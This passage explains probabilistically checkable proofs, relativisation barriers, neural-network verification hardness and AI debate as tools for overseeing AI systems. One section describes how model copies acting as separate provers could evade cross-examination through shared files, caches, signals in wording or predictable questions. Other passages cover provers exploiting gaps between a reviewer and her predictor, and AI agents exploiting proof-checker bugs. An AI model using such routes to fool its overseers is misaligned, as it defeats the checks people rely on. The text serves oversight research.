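A prover that can't adapt its answers to earlier questions is equivalent to a written table of answers. For example, in their textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak turn the protocol for telling graphs apart into a written proof. The proof has one bit for every possible labelled graph, which records whether that graph is a shuffled A or a shuffled B. The verifier shuffles a graph as before, but looks up one bit instead of asking a prover. A false claim still passes at most half the time. For graphs with 20 dots, the table has about 10⁵⁷ entries.

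Fortnow and colleagues showed that this works in general. A problem has a multi-prover interactive proof exactly when it has a written proof, possibly exponentially long, that a polynomial-time verifier can check by looking up entries of its choice. Listing each prover's reply to every sequence of questions it might receive turns the provers into a written proof. Two provers can replace a written proof if the verifier asks the first for each entry it wants to read and asks the second to confirm one of them. Written proofs and separated provers serve the same purpose for the verifier because both fix the answers before it chooses where to look.

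So MIP = NEXP is also a theorem about spot-checking exponentially long texts. Theorists soon looked for a version of the theorem for NP, the small-scale version of NEXP. Between 1991 and 1992, the number of bits of the proof the verifier had to read fell from a power of log n to about log n · log log n, then to about √(log n), and finally to a constant.

### The PCP theorem

Arora, Lund and colleagues took that last step in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*. PCP stands for *probabilistically checkable proof*. The theorem states that there is a fixed number q such that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time verifier which, on an input of length n, tosses at most c·log n coins (where c is a constant that may depend on the problem) and reads at most q bits of the proof. The verifier satisfies these conditions:

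- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier accepts any purported proof with probability at most 1/2.

In symbols, NP = PCP(log n, 1), where the first entry limits the number of coin tosses and the second limits the number of bits read, both up to a constant factor.

The limit on coins keeps the proof short. With c·log₂ n coins there are only nᶜ possible outcomes, so the verifier can read at most q·nᶜ positions across all of them, and the proof needs no others. If the verifier can toss polynomially many coins, the proof can be exponentially long, and reading a constant number of bits is enough for all of NEXP.

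The number q doesn't grow with the length of the proof. Twenty repetitions bring the error below one in a million and require reading 20q bits of the proof, though the verifier still has to read the whole claim. Arora and Barak say that a check can read as few as three bits, but it may then need more repetitions.

The theorem applies to mathematics too, because "this statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols" is an NP claim. Arora and Barak mention a newspaper headline about the discovery, "New shortcut found for long math proofs!" The shortcut helps only the reader, because the writer still has to find an ordinary proof and then encode it.

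### Why ordinary proofs resist spot checks

Suppose a proof consists of 1,000 clauses and one is wrong. A reader who checks one clause at random misses the error 99.9% of the time, and a reader who checks 100 misses it about 90% of the time. If the proof has a million clauses, a reader who checks 100 misses the error 99.99% of the time.

This is a realistic worry, because the record of a false computation may contain only one error. It can begin with the right input, follow the rules for a million steps, break them once, and then follow them again to the wrong answer. In 1988, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis doubted that there was a general way around this, because "computation is an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object" (quoted in Arora and Barak).

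Now suppose the proof can be encoded so that at least 5% of the possible checks fail whenever the claim is false. Then 100 random checks miss the error with probability at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, however long the proof is.

The PCP theorem guarantees such a gap. By an equivalent form of the theorem, a polynomial-time program can convert any NP claim into a list of three-variable clauses that some assignment satisfies in full if the claim is true. If the claim is false, every assignment fails at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Johan Håstad later showed that this fraction can be almost 1/8, so 5% is achievable.

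This form connects the theorem to the two provers. If every assignment fails at least 5% of the clauses, each round of the clause-versus-variable game catches cheaters with probability at least 5%/3, or one in 60. Their chance of escaping detection for 300 rounds is below 0.7%. The provers send only a few bits per round. Arora and colleagues point out that theirs was the first two-prover, one-round proof system to need only logarithmically many coin flips and a constant number of bits of communication.

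### How an encoding spreads an error

The *Hadamard code* shows how encoding makes errors easier to find. To encode a string of bits, take every possible subset of its positions, add up the bits in that subset, and write 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Here are the encodings of 101 and 111:

| Subset of positions | none | 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
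| Encoding of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding of 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two strings differ only in their second bit, but their encodings differ in the four of eight places where the subset includes position 2. The encodings of any two different strings differ in exactly half their entries, even if the strings are a million bits long and differ in one bit.

A dishonest prover could write a table that doesn't encode anything. The *linearity test*, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1990, guards against this by reading three bits. The verifier picks two random subsets and forms a third from the positions that belong to exactly one of them. It then checks that the entries for the first two subsets add up to the entry for the third, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. In the table for 101, the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3} both have the entry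 1, and {1, 3} has the entry 0, which equals 1 + 1.

A genuine encoding always passes. If a table passes with probability ρ > 1/2, it agrees with some genuine encoding in at least a fraction ρ of its entries. A table that differs from every genuine encoding in more than 5% of its entries therefore fails each test with probability greater than 5%, and the chance that it passes 100 tests is less than 0.6%.

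A table with very few wrong entries will usually pass, but the verifier can work around those entries. To find the value for a subset S, it picks a random subset T, looks up the entry for T and the entry for the set of positions in exactly one of S and T, and adds them. Each lookup lands on a random entry, so if 5% of the table is wrong, the result is right at least 90% of the time, even if the entry for S itself is wrong.

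Arora and Barak use this code to build a complete proof system for an NP problem. The claim is that a list of equations such as u₁u₂ + u₃u₄ = 1 has a solution in 0s and 1s, again with 1 + 1 = 0. The proof contains two tables. Table f is the Hadamard encoding of the solution u, and table g is the encoding of all the products uᵢuⱼ. The verifier makes three kinds of check:

1. It runs the linearity test on both tables.
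2. It checks that g contains the products of the bits in f. It multiplies two random entries of f and compares the result with the corresponding entry of g. If the tables don't match, each such comparison fails with probability at least 1/4.
3. It picks a random subset of the equations and adds them together. The left-hand side is a sum of products, so its value is a single entry of g, and the verifier compares it with the sum of the right-hand sides.

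The last check catches an error half the time, even if only one equation in 1,000 fails, because a random subset includes that equation half the time and the sum then comes out wrong. If several equations fail, exactly half of all subsets include an odd number of them, so the sum is still wrong half the time. In this simple version, the verifier reads a few thousand bits, however many equations there are.

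However, the proof is extremely long. For 100 variables, f has about 10³⁰ entries and g about 10³⁰¹⁰. To get a proof of polynomial length, Arora and colleagues combined this system with encodings based on polynomials, which are much shorter but require the verifier to read more bits. They did this using *composition*, a method that Arora and Shmuel Safra had invented. The verifier asks for a second proof that its check would succeed, and spot-checks that proof instead of reading all the bits the check needs. If each verifier reads about log n bits for an input of length n, a claim of a billion bits requires reading about 30 bits at first and about 5 after composition. The statement left for the Hadamard code is so small that the whole proof stays polynomial in length, even though the code's encoding of that statement is exponentially long.

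### Interactive oracle proofs

A PCP is written all at once, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof can respond to each message but has to read all of it. *Interactive oracle proofs* combine interaction with spot-checking. In each round, the prover writes a long string, the verifier reads a few places in it and sends a random challenge, and the prover's next string may depend on that challenge. In *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner showed that such proofs cover all of NEXP, as PCPs do.

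Interaction makes the proof shorter. *Short Interactive Oracle Proofs with Constant Query Complexity, via Composition and Sumcheck* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2016) gives a three-round interactive oracle proof that some input makes a given circuit output 1. The proof's total length is proportional to the size of the circuit, and the verifier reads only a constant number of bits. At the time, nobody knew how to achieve both with a PCP alone. Most practical proof systems now start from an interactive oracle proof, according to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026).

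The verifier still needs some way to keep each string fixed while it chooses which bits to read. If it just asked a prover for bit 17 and then bit 4,000, the second answer could depend on the first question. Deployed systems usually rely on cryptography to prevent this.

### Copies of a model as separate provers

An AI developer can keep provers apart more easily than police can keep suspects apart. It can load the same model onto two machines, give each copy the same claim and question each one separately. Guan and colleagues observe that rewinding, which means restoring a model to a saved state, has much the same effect, because the restored model has no memory of the other questions. Cross-examination, a technique for debates between AI systems, also relies on this.

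Copies of one model may coordinate without talking, because they have the same training and tend to reason alike. This doesn't threaten soundness by itself. The proof systems behind MIP = NEXP are sound even if the provers agree on any strategy beforehand, and identical reasoning gives them no advantage over that.

They can do better if either copy can work out what the other was asked. Shared files, a common cache or internet access could carry that information. An interviewer who quotes one copy's answer to the other could also pass it on, since the wording may contain a signal. Predictable questions are just as harmful. Suppose the verifier in the game with four clauses always asks the second prover about x. The second copy can always answer 1, and the first can also give x the value 1 and choose whatever y its clause requires. They then win every round without communicating. A human interviewer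 who follows up on whatever looks most suspicious may be predictable in this way, so the questions should come from a random number generator.

Agreement between the copies also shows only that their answers are consistent, and two copies with the same false belief will agree about it. In the clause-versus-variable game, separation forces the provers to stick to one assignment, and the verifier can then detect a wrong assignment by checking it against the clauses. If an overseer asks two copies whether a business plan is ethical and has nothing like the clauses to check their answers against, their agreement is weak evidence.

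If a problem has several solutions, two honest copies must describe the same one, or the verifier will reject a true claim. Babai and colleagues raise this point, and the best general remedy they know is for each prover to find the alphabetically first solution, which may be much harder than finding any solution at all. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two honest copies asked about a large design could easily describe different designs. The developer could write the design down and give it to both, but then a program could check the written version directly. Separate provers are most useful when the object is too large to write down and check directly.

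### Reading a few lines of a long argument

The PCP theorem suggests another arrangement, in which an AI writes a very long argument and a human reads a few randomly chosen lines. The developer can easily keep the text fixed by saving it before choosing the lines. But an argument in English isn't an error-correcting code, so a mistake can appear in just one line. If one line in 10,000 contains the fatal mistake, a human who reads 100 random lines will miss it 99% of the time, even if they judge every line they read correctly.

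It is hard to see how an AI could encode such an argument. The English counterpart of a Hadamard entry would be a sentence like "an odd number of these 5,000 statements are true", and no human can tell whether that is right. A PCP verifier doesn't have to make that kind of judgment because equations determine what each entry should be, but an argument about whether a drug trial was well designed has no such equations.

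The theorem applies if someone first translates the argument into a formal language. But an ordinary computer can then often check every line, so spot checks are useful only when the proof is too long for that or the verifier is very weak. Reading three bits, such as 0, 1 and 1, also wouldn't help a human understand the argument. Their confidence would come entirely from the theorem and from having translated the claim correctly.

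In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. The judge still reads only a few lines, but relies on each system to point out any bad line in the other's argument.

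## Why the theorems do not apply directly to human judgment

Before a prover can prove a claim to a verifier, someone has to state it mathematically. Aaronson asks how anyone would do that for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and whether doing so isn't "like, 90% of the problem". A developer can formalise as much as possible, which already works well in mathematics and parts of software but falls well short of the claim Aaronson has in mind. Alternatively, the developer can leave the judgment to a person and prove only that the AI used that person's answers correctly, but then the proofs of IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem no longer work.

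### Where formal statements already work

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem together with its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. This is an ordinary NP proof, with no interaction or randomness.

Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians can't check every result they rely on, so they tend to believe papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Those habits are little help when an AI produces hundreds of papers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Because of a sign error, it later withdrew three, none of which had Lean code. In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture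 from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the people who rushed to check it used con-leche, a proof checker he had just created.

They wanted a second checker because a bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit one except when somebody asked it to, but Lean's developers took the risk seriously. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and that users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is.

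The kernel checks the proof, but a person still has to check that the theorem is the intended one. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That slip does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement and people would soon notice the failure. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone typed the conditions n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 2, no number would meet both, and Lean would accept a very short proof that shows nothing about the intended theorem.

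For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries.

Reading a theorem's statement can also take a lot of work. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that the standard library lacks. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, with about 5,600 lines of AI-written code defining the terms in the statement. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully. The working proof is by far the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong entry in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false.

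A definition of safe behaviour that leaves out something important is easier to satisfy than a correct one, so proving that an AI satisfies a definition is not evidence that the definition is right. Mathematicians agree on what a finite simple group is, but nobody has a comparable definition of an AI that does what people want.

Many useful claims fall between these extremes. Engineers can state precisely that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that a faster version of a function gives the same outputs as the old one. An AI can prove such claims in Lean, and an overseer then needs to trust only the statement and Lean's kernel.

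### Formal questions about neural networks

Some questions about an AI system are mathematical. A neural network is a list of numbers and a rule for combining them, so "does any input make this network output 1?" has a precise meaning. But the question is NP-hard, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The reason is that a network can imitate a logical formula. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They can express logic as follows:

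- NOT y is 1 − y.
- y AND z is ReLU(y + z − 1).
- y OR z is 1 − ReLU(1 − y − z).

For inputs of 0 and 1 these agree with the logic, but a network also accepts numbers in between. The four clauses from the clause-versus-variable game (x OR y, x OR NOT y, NOT x OR y, and NOT x OR NOT y) have no common solution, yet each comes out as 1 at x = y = 1/2. To fix this, we subtract x − ReLU(2x − 1) from the network's output for each variable x. This penalty is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the output at (1/2, 1/2) falls from 1 to 0. The network can then output 1 for some inputs from 0 to 1 if and only if the formula has a solution.

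In the 2017 paper that introduced the verification tool Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification is hard even for very small networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for networks that are four units wide and take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that adding random noise to the weights doesn't make exact verification easy either.

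A network's worst output is harder to estimate when the network runs repeatedly on its own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that, for networks four units wide, even estimating the worst output over a given number of steps is NEXP-hard when that number is written in binary. With no limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every network.

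If P ≠ NP, these theorems rule out a fast method that gives the right answer for every network, but they don't show that any particular network is hard to verify. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the tradeoff in existing tools. A *complete* verifier always determines whether a network has the desired property but may need exponential time, while an *incomplete* verifier runs in polynomial time but fails to confirm some networks that do have the property. Networks trained on real data might have enough structure to be easier to verify than the worst case, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that nobody knows which structural assumptions would be natural, or whether trained networks satisfy them.

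Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, draws a more sweeping conclusion. No procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and fast all at once, though any two of the three are possible. Part of the argument is the NP-hardness of verification. (Rice's theorem makes every non-trivial question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs undecidable, but Agarwal points out that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so NP-hardness is the relevant obstacle for them.)

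The rest of Agarwal's argument is about testing. In a simple example, a system outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If no test input falls between 0.04 and 0.06, an aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 will give identical results, so a cautious tester has to reject both. But anyone who can read θ can compare it with 0.05. This half of the argument therefore limits overseers who see only a system's outputs, whereas an AI developer also has the weights.

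The hardness results also concern a verifier working alone, and interactive proofs were invented for problems the verifier can't solve alone. If inputs and arithmetic have finite precision, the sum-check protocol can verify the claim "no input makes this network output 1", because it is equivalent to the claim that a formula has no solutions. The difficulty is again that the honest prover would need exponential time using any known method that works for all networks.

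A proof that takes less computation might exist for the networks people care about. Christiano makes this hope precise by considering a network that maps 2n input bits to n numbers, where an output with all n numbers negative counts as a catastrophe. If the weights are random and the outputs behave like coin tosses, each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of catastrophe. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should be catastrophic. A network with none would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in its weights explained it. Christiano's *no-coincidence conjecture* is that a short certificate can always distinguish such a network from a random one with, say, 99% confidence.

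Aaronson suspects that when a network avoids the catastrophe, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". If so, some safe networks would have no short certificate of safety, and an overseer who required one would have to reject them.

### An attempt to verify an AI's behaviour by interactive proof

In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021), Carlson tries to apply the theory directly to behaviour. Carlson imagines a rapid succession of AI generations, each much more capable than the one before. Humans would verify the first generation, and each generation would verify the next.

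The proposal assumes that a control system made of axioms and rules produces all the AI's behaviour. Every axiom and rule gets its own prime number, and every behaviour gets the product of the primes used to derive it. If rule 5 combines axioms 2 and 3, the resulting behaviour is number 30. Numbers that are not divisible by any of the assigned primes represent forbidden behaviours. The verifier picks behaviours at random, and the prover either derives each one from the axioms or declares it unsafe.

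It is hard to see what the prover contributes, because a verifier that has the list of primes can divide by them itself. The product also loses the order of the steps, as Carlson acknowledges, so "check the badge, then open the door" would get the same number as "open the door, then check the badge". Random sampling will almost never find a rare dangerous behaviour. Carlson writes of error rates as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but such a rate applies only to the tests on the sampled behaviours.

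Carlson's method for detecting tampering has a better foundation. The verifier compares the AI's control program with a trusted copy by turning both into polynomials and evaluating them at a random point in a finite field. This works for *read-once branching programs*, flowcharts that read each variable at most once along any path. Even if the two programs differ on only one input, the test will probably detect the difference. But a match doesn't show that the trusted copy is safe, and a large neural network isn't a flowchart of this kind.

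Carlson also concedes that, in general, nobody can currently describe ethical axioms precisely, so the proposal still lacks the part that Aaronson put at 90%.

### Treating the human as an oracle

The usual reply to the formalisation problem is to leave human judgment undefined and treat the person as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. The formal claim is then about a computation that consults the oracle. For example, an AI might claim that a certain reviewer would approve exactly three of eight case files. "Approve" needs no definition, because anybody can show her a file and see what she decides.

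Suppose the files are labelled 000 to 111, and she would approve only files 100, 010 and 110. Let H(x) be 1 if she would approve file x and 0 if not. The three approved labels are also the assignments that satisfy the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT x₃, so the sum-check protocol can begin exactly as it did for that formula. The prover works out the polynomial that fits all eight verdicts and sends its first line. With challenges of 5, 20 and 7, an honest prover ends by claiming that the polynomial equals 46 at (5, 20, 7). The prover that began with a false count of four ends by claiming 89.

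To decide between them, the verifier has to find the true value for itself. It could do this with the formula by substituting 5, 20 and 7, but with the reviewer it would have to ask about case file (5, 20, 7), which doesn't exist. The protocol fails at this last step, after every earlier check has passed.

The value 46 does have a mathematical meaning. It is a weighted sum of the reviewer's verdicts, modulo 101:

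Ĥ(r₁, r₂, r₃) = Σ over files x of H(x) · w₁ · w₂ · w₃

where wᵢ is rᵢ if the i-th digit of x is 1, and 1 − rᵢ if it is 0. At (5, 20, 7) none of the eight weights is zero, so the verifier needs all eight verdicts. If the reviewer would also approve file 111, which has weight 5 × 20 × 7 = 700, the value changes from 46 to 39. Asking about eight files is easy, but labels of 100 digits would mean about 10³⁰ files. The verifier can't ask the prover for the value either, because that is the very claim it is trying to check.

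The proofs of MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem have the same limitation. They also turn the conditions to be checked into polynomials, and a condition that depends on a person's answer has no polynomial that the verifier can evaluate.

A developer could replace the reviewer with a program that predicts her verdicts. The theorems apply to the program because its computation can be written as algebra, but the proof then shows only what the program would approve. If the program and the reviewer disagree about some files, training will reward the prover for finding those files.

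### Results that survive an oracle

Complexity theorists say that a result *relativises* if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. A common test uses a *random oracle*, whose answer to each possible question is set by a coin toss and then stays fixed. Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP = PSPACE fails for a random oracle with probability 1.

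For example, consider the claim that the oracle answers yes to an even number of the 2ⁿ questions that are n bits long. A machine with polynomial memory can check this by going through the questions one at a time, remembering only its place and whether the number of yes answers so far is even. Suppose the claim is true and an honest prover convinces the verifier. If we then reverse the oracle's answer to one question chosen at random, the claim becomes false, but a prover that answers as if nothing had changed will still convince the verifier unless the verifier asks the oracle that question. If n is 100 and the verifier asks a million questions, the chance that it asks that question is below 1 in 10²⁴.

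The same argument holds with two separate provers, so MIP = NEXP also fails for a random oracle. In 1994, Fortnow constructed an oracle for which the PCP theorem fails.

Based on these failures, Geoffrey Irving has proposed the heuristic that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. An overseer can ask people questions, but can't treat them as circuits or evaluate them at field points. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) raises the same objection to using IP = PSPACE with human judges.

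Irving attaches several caveats to this rule. He hasn't defined exactly what a non-relativising result is. Someone may find a useful application that breaks the rule, which he thinks could be good news, because techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule is meant for verifiers that resemble humans, and a developer with a stronger verifier can use other techniques. A result that relativises may still be useless for safety, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but an AI may also have intuitions of its own that it can't justify to anybody.

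People are in some ways less reliable than an oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question. They can be inconsistent, tired or talked into things. But their judgments of similar cases are usually related, and a random oracle's are not. A reviewer who rejects one case file, for example, will probably reject a near-copy of it. So failure for a random oracle rules out methods that work for every possible judge, but a method could still exploit some regularity in the way people judge.

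### Algebrisation

Sum-check would work if the verifier could query the oracle at field points. In the example, it would query the point (5, 20, 7), receive 46, and reject the claim of 89. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson developed this idea into *algebrisation*. A *low-degree extension* of an oracle is a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on every ordinary query and also has values at all other field points. The half of IP = PSPACE that needs algebra still holds in a modified form. If a machine with polynomial memory can solve a problem by consulting an oracle, a prover can prove the answer to a verifier that can query a low-degree extension of that oracle. Aaronson and Wigderson were studying the limits of such techniques, and showed that these alone cannot settle whether P equals NP.

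In *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner consider an oracle that is a random low-degree polynomial and is available to everyone. They show that, under a standard assumption about hash functions, NP computations that consult this oracle have short proofs that can be checked quickly. A trusted party or a hardware device could implement the oracle, because it can be simulated efficiently.

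A person can't supply values of the extension of her own judgment. Somebody would have to collect all her verdicts in advance and compute the extension from them, which defeats the purpose, or ask her for a number between 0 and 100 for a case file that doesn't exist. Her answer would have to be consistent with every verdict she would give on the real files. Algebrisation therefore identifies the extra power the verifier would need, but gives no way for a human to supply it.

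### Why no single-prover method covers every computation

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that with one prover in the random oracle model (ROM), no succinct argument works for all computations, whether or not it uses polynomials. An *argument* is a proof system that has to be sound only against provers with limited computing power, and it is *succinct* if checking takes much less computation than redoing the work.

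The failure of IP = PSPACE involved 2ⁿ questions, more than any real AI could ask. This theorem also covers computations that an AI could easily carry out. For every running time t (within the usual technical conditions), there is a computation of about t steps that no argument can prove to a verifier whose number of oracle questions grows more slowly than t. In symbols,

DTIMEᴼ[t] ⊄ IARGᴼ[vq = o(t)]

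The left side is the class of problems that a machine can solve in about t steps with a random oracle O. The right side is the class of problems with interactive arguments in which vq, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle, becomes a vanishing fraction of t as t grows.

The computation starts from a string x and generates t questions from it. It divides the questions into blocks and outputs one bit for each block, 0 if the number of yes answers in the block is even and 1 if it is odd. The prover claims that the output is y. Reversing any one answer changes the output.

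Now suppose that t is a million, that the verifier asks only 1,000 questions, and that an honest prover convinces it at least 2/3 of the time. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Start with an oracle f for which the output really is y.
2. Pick one of the million questions at random and reverse its answer. Call the new oracle f′. The claim that the output is y is now false.
3. A cheating prover that can consult f′ runs the honest prover's program. Whenever the program asks the changed question, the cheating prover gives it the old answer. The program therefore sends the same messages as it would have sent with f.
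4. The verifier can notice a difference only by asking the changed question itself, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 1,000.

So the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − 1/1,000, or about 66.6%, but soundness allows at most 1/3. To lower the probability to 1/3, the verifier would have to ask at least a third of the million questions.

Extra rounds don't help, because the cheating prover can copy the honest one in every round. Cryptography doesn't help either. It protects a verifier against provers that lack the computing power to cheat, but this prover needs only to run the honest program and ask the million questions. Barbara and colleagues prove the theorem for protocols that allow many rounds and cheating provers with limited computing power.

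The encodings behind the PCP theorem don't help the verifier check the human answers themselves. A prover could encode all million answers in a table and then prove that the output follows from it. But a table that encodes the answers of f is as well formed as one that encodes the answers of f′, and the verifier has no encoded copy of the real answers to compare it with. Proof systems can show that a conclusion follows from a list of human judgments, but the verifier still has to ask people to find out whether they would make those judgments.

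Barbara and colleagues have a companion theorem for claims that something exists, such as a design t bits long that would pass t of the oracle's tests. Here the verifier can ask far more than t questions, but the total length of the prover's messages must grow at least as fast as t. If the messages were much shorter than the design, there would be too few different messages to point the verifier towards each of the 2ᵗ possible designs, and the verifier would never examine most of them. So in general the prover can't do much better than send the design. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) builds on this work to show that, in general, a prover also can't convince an overseer while keeping the supporting evidence secret.

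*How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen and colleagues, explains that the difficulty comes from outputs that depend on every answer being right. One such output is whether a reviewer would approve an odd number of files, which few people want to know, but more natural claims can have the same dependence. For example, "the reviewer would approve every one of these 5,000 components" is false if even one component is bad, and a spot check would probably miss a single bad component.

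The theorem does not rule out protocols that change one of its conditions. Chen and colleagues, and later Guan and colleagues, consider only computations whose output is still correct when a few answers are wrong, while *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* uses an oracle that signs its answers. Debate adds a second prover with the opposite interest, which can point the verifier to the one reversed answer among the million, so the verifier has to ask only that question.

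## Debate: two competing provers before a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks that are too complicated for a human to judge directly. Two AI systems, called Alice and Bob, compete to convince a judge, and one wins only if the other loses. The basic game has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
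3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The debates are for training, so once the systems are trained, the developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as chess and Go programs do.

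Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before that last reply would have picked Alaska, so the debate has to continue until one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind.

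Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, even if Hawaii is better than both Alaska and Bali. Switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska, so she loses. This rule keeps debates short. The full case for a destination covers weather, prices and dozens of other points, with objections to each and replies to the objections. The judge follows only one line of argument and relies on each debater to direct it towards the weakest point in the other's case.

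The whole approach depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### From NP to PSPACE

To find out how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time program H. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, Bob argues that it is no, and H outputs 1 if Alice wins. Both debaters have unlimited computing power. The class of questions they can settle grows with the number of statements:

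| Statements | Alice should win if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many | the same, with n growing with the question | PSPACE |

In a debate of one statement, Alice supplies a certificate and the judge H checks it. If Bob can then reply, Alice needs a statement he can't refute. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best destination, because Bob can name a better one whenever Alice's choice isn't the best. The classes ΣₙP are levels of the polynomial hierarchy.

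The last row is the theorem

DEBATE = PSPACE

and its proof is short because a quantified formula is already a game. As Stockmeyer and Meyer showed, every PSPACE problem can take the form ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃…φ. Alice chooses the values of the ∃ variables, Bob chooses the values of the ∀ variables, and H works out whether φ is true for those values. If the whole formula is true, Alice can always find a winning choice, whatever Bob does. If it is false, Bob can. Debate can't settle anything beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can play through all possible debates one at a time, as it can with games of Reversi.

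A single prover can reach the same class, since IP = PSPACE, but the judge of a debate needs no random coins or finite fields and does not have to accept any chance of error. A rejection is also more informative in a debate, because if both debaters play perfectly, the verdict is correct whichever side wins. However, the judge depends on the debater with the correct answer to play well.

### Narrowing a dispute to one number

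Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. There are 18 primes up to 64. Suppose Alice claims there are 19. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
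| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up in each row and then tests whether 51 is prime. Bob wins because 51 is 3 × 17. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false, so Bob can always pick a half with a false count. If Alice had claimed 18 and given true counts throughout, Bob could not have won.

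For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, a debate halves the range 100 times, and the judge still tests only one number. The best exact method known to Irving and colleagues takes about 2⁵⁰ (a million billion) steps.

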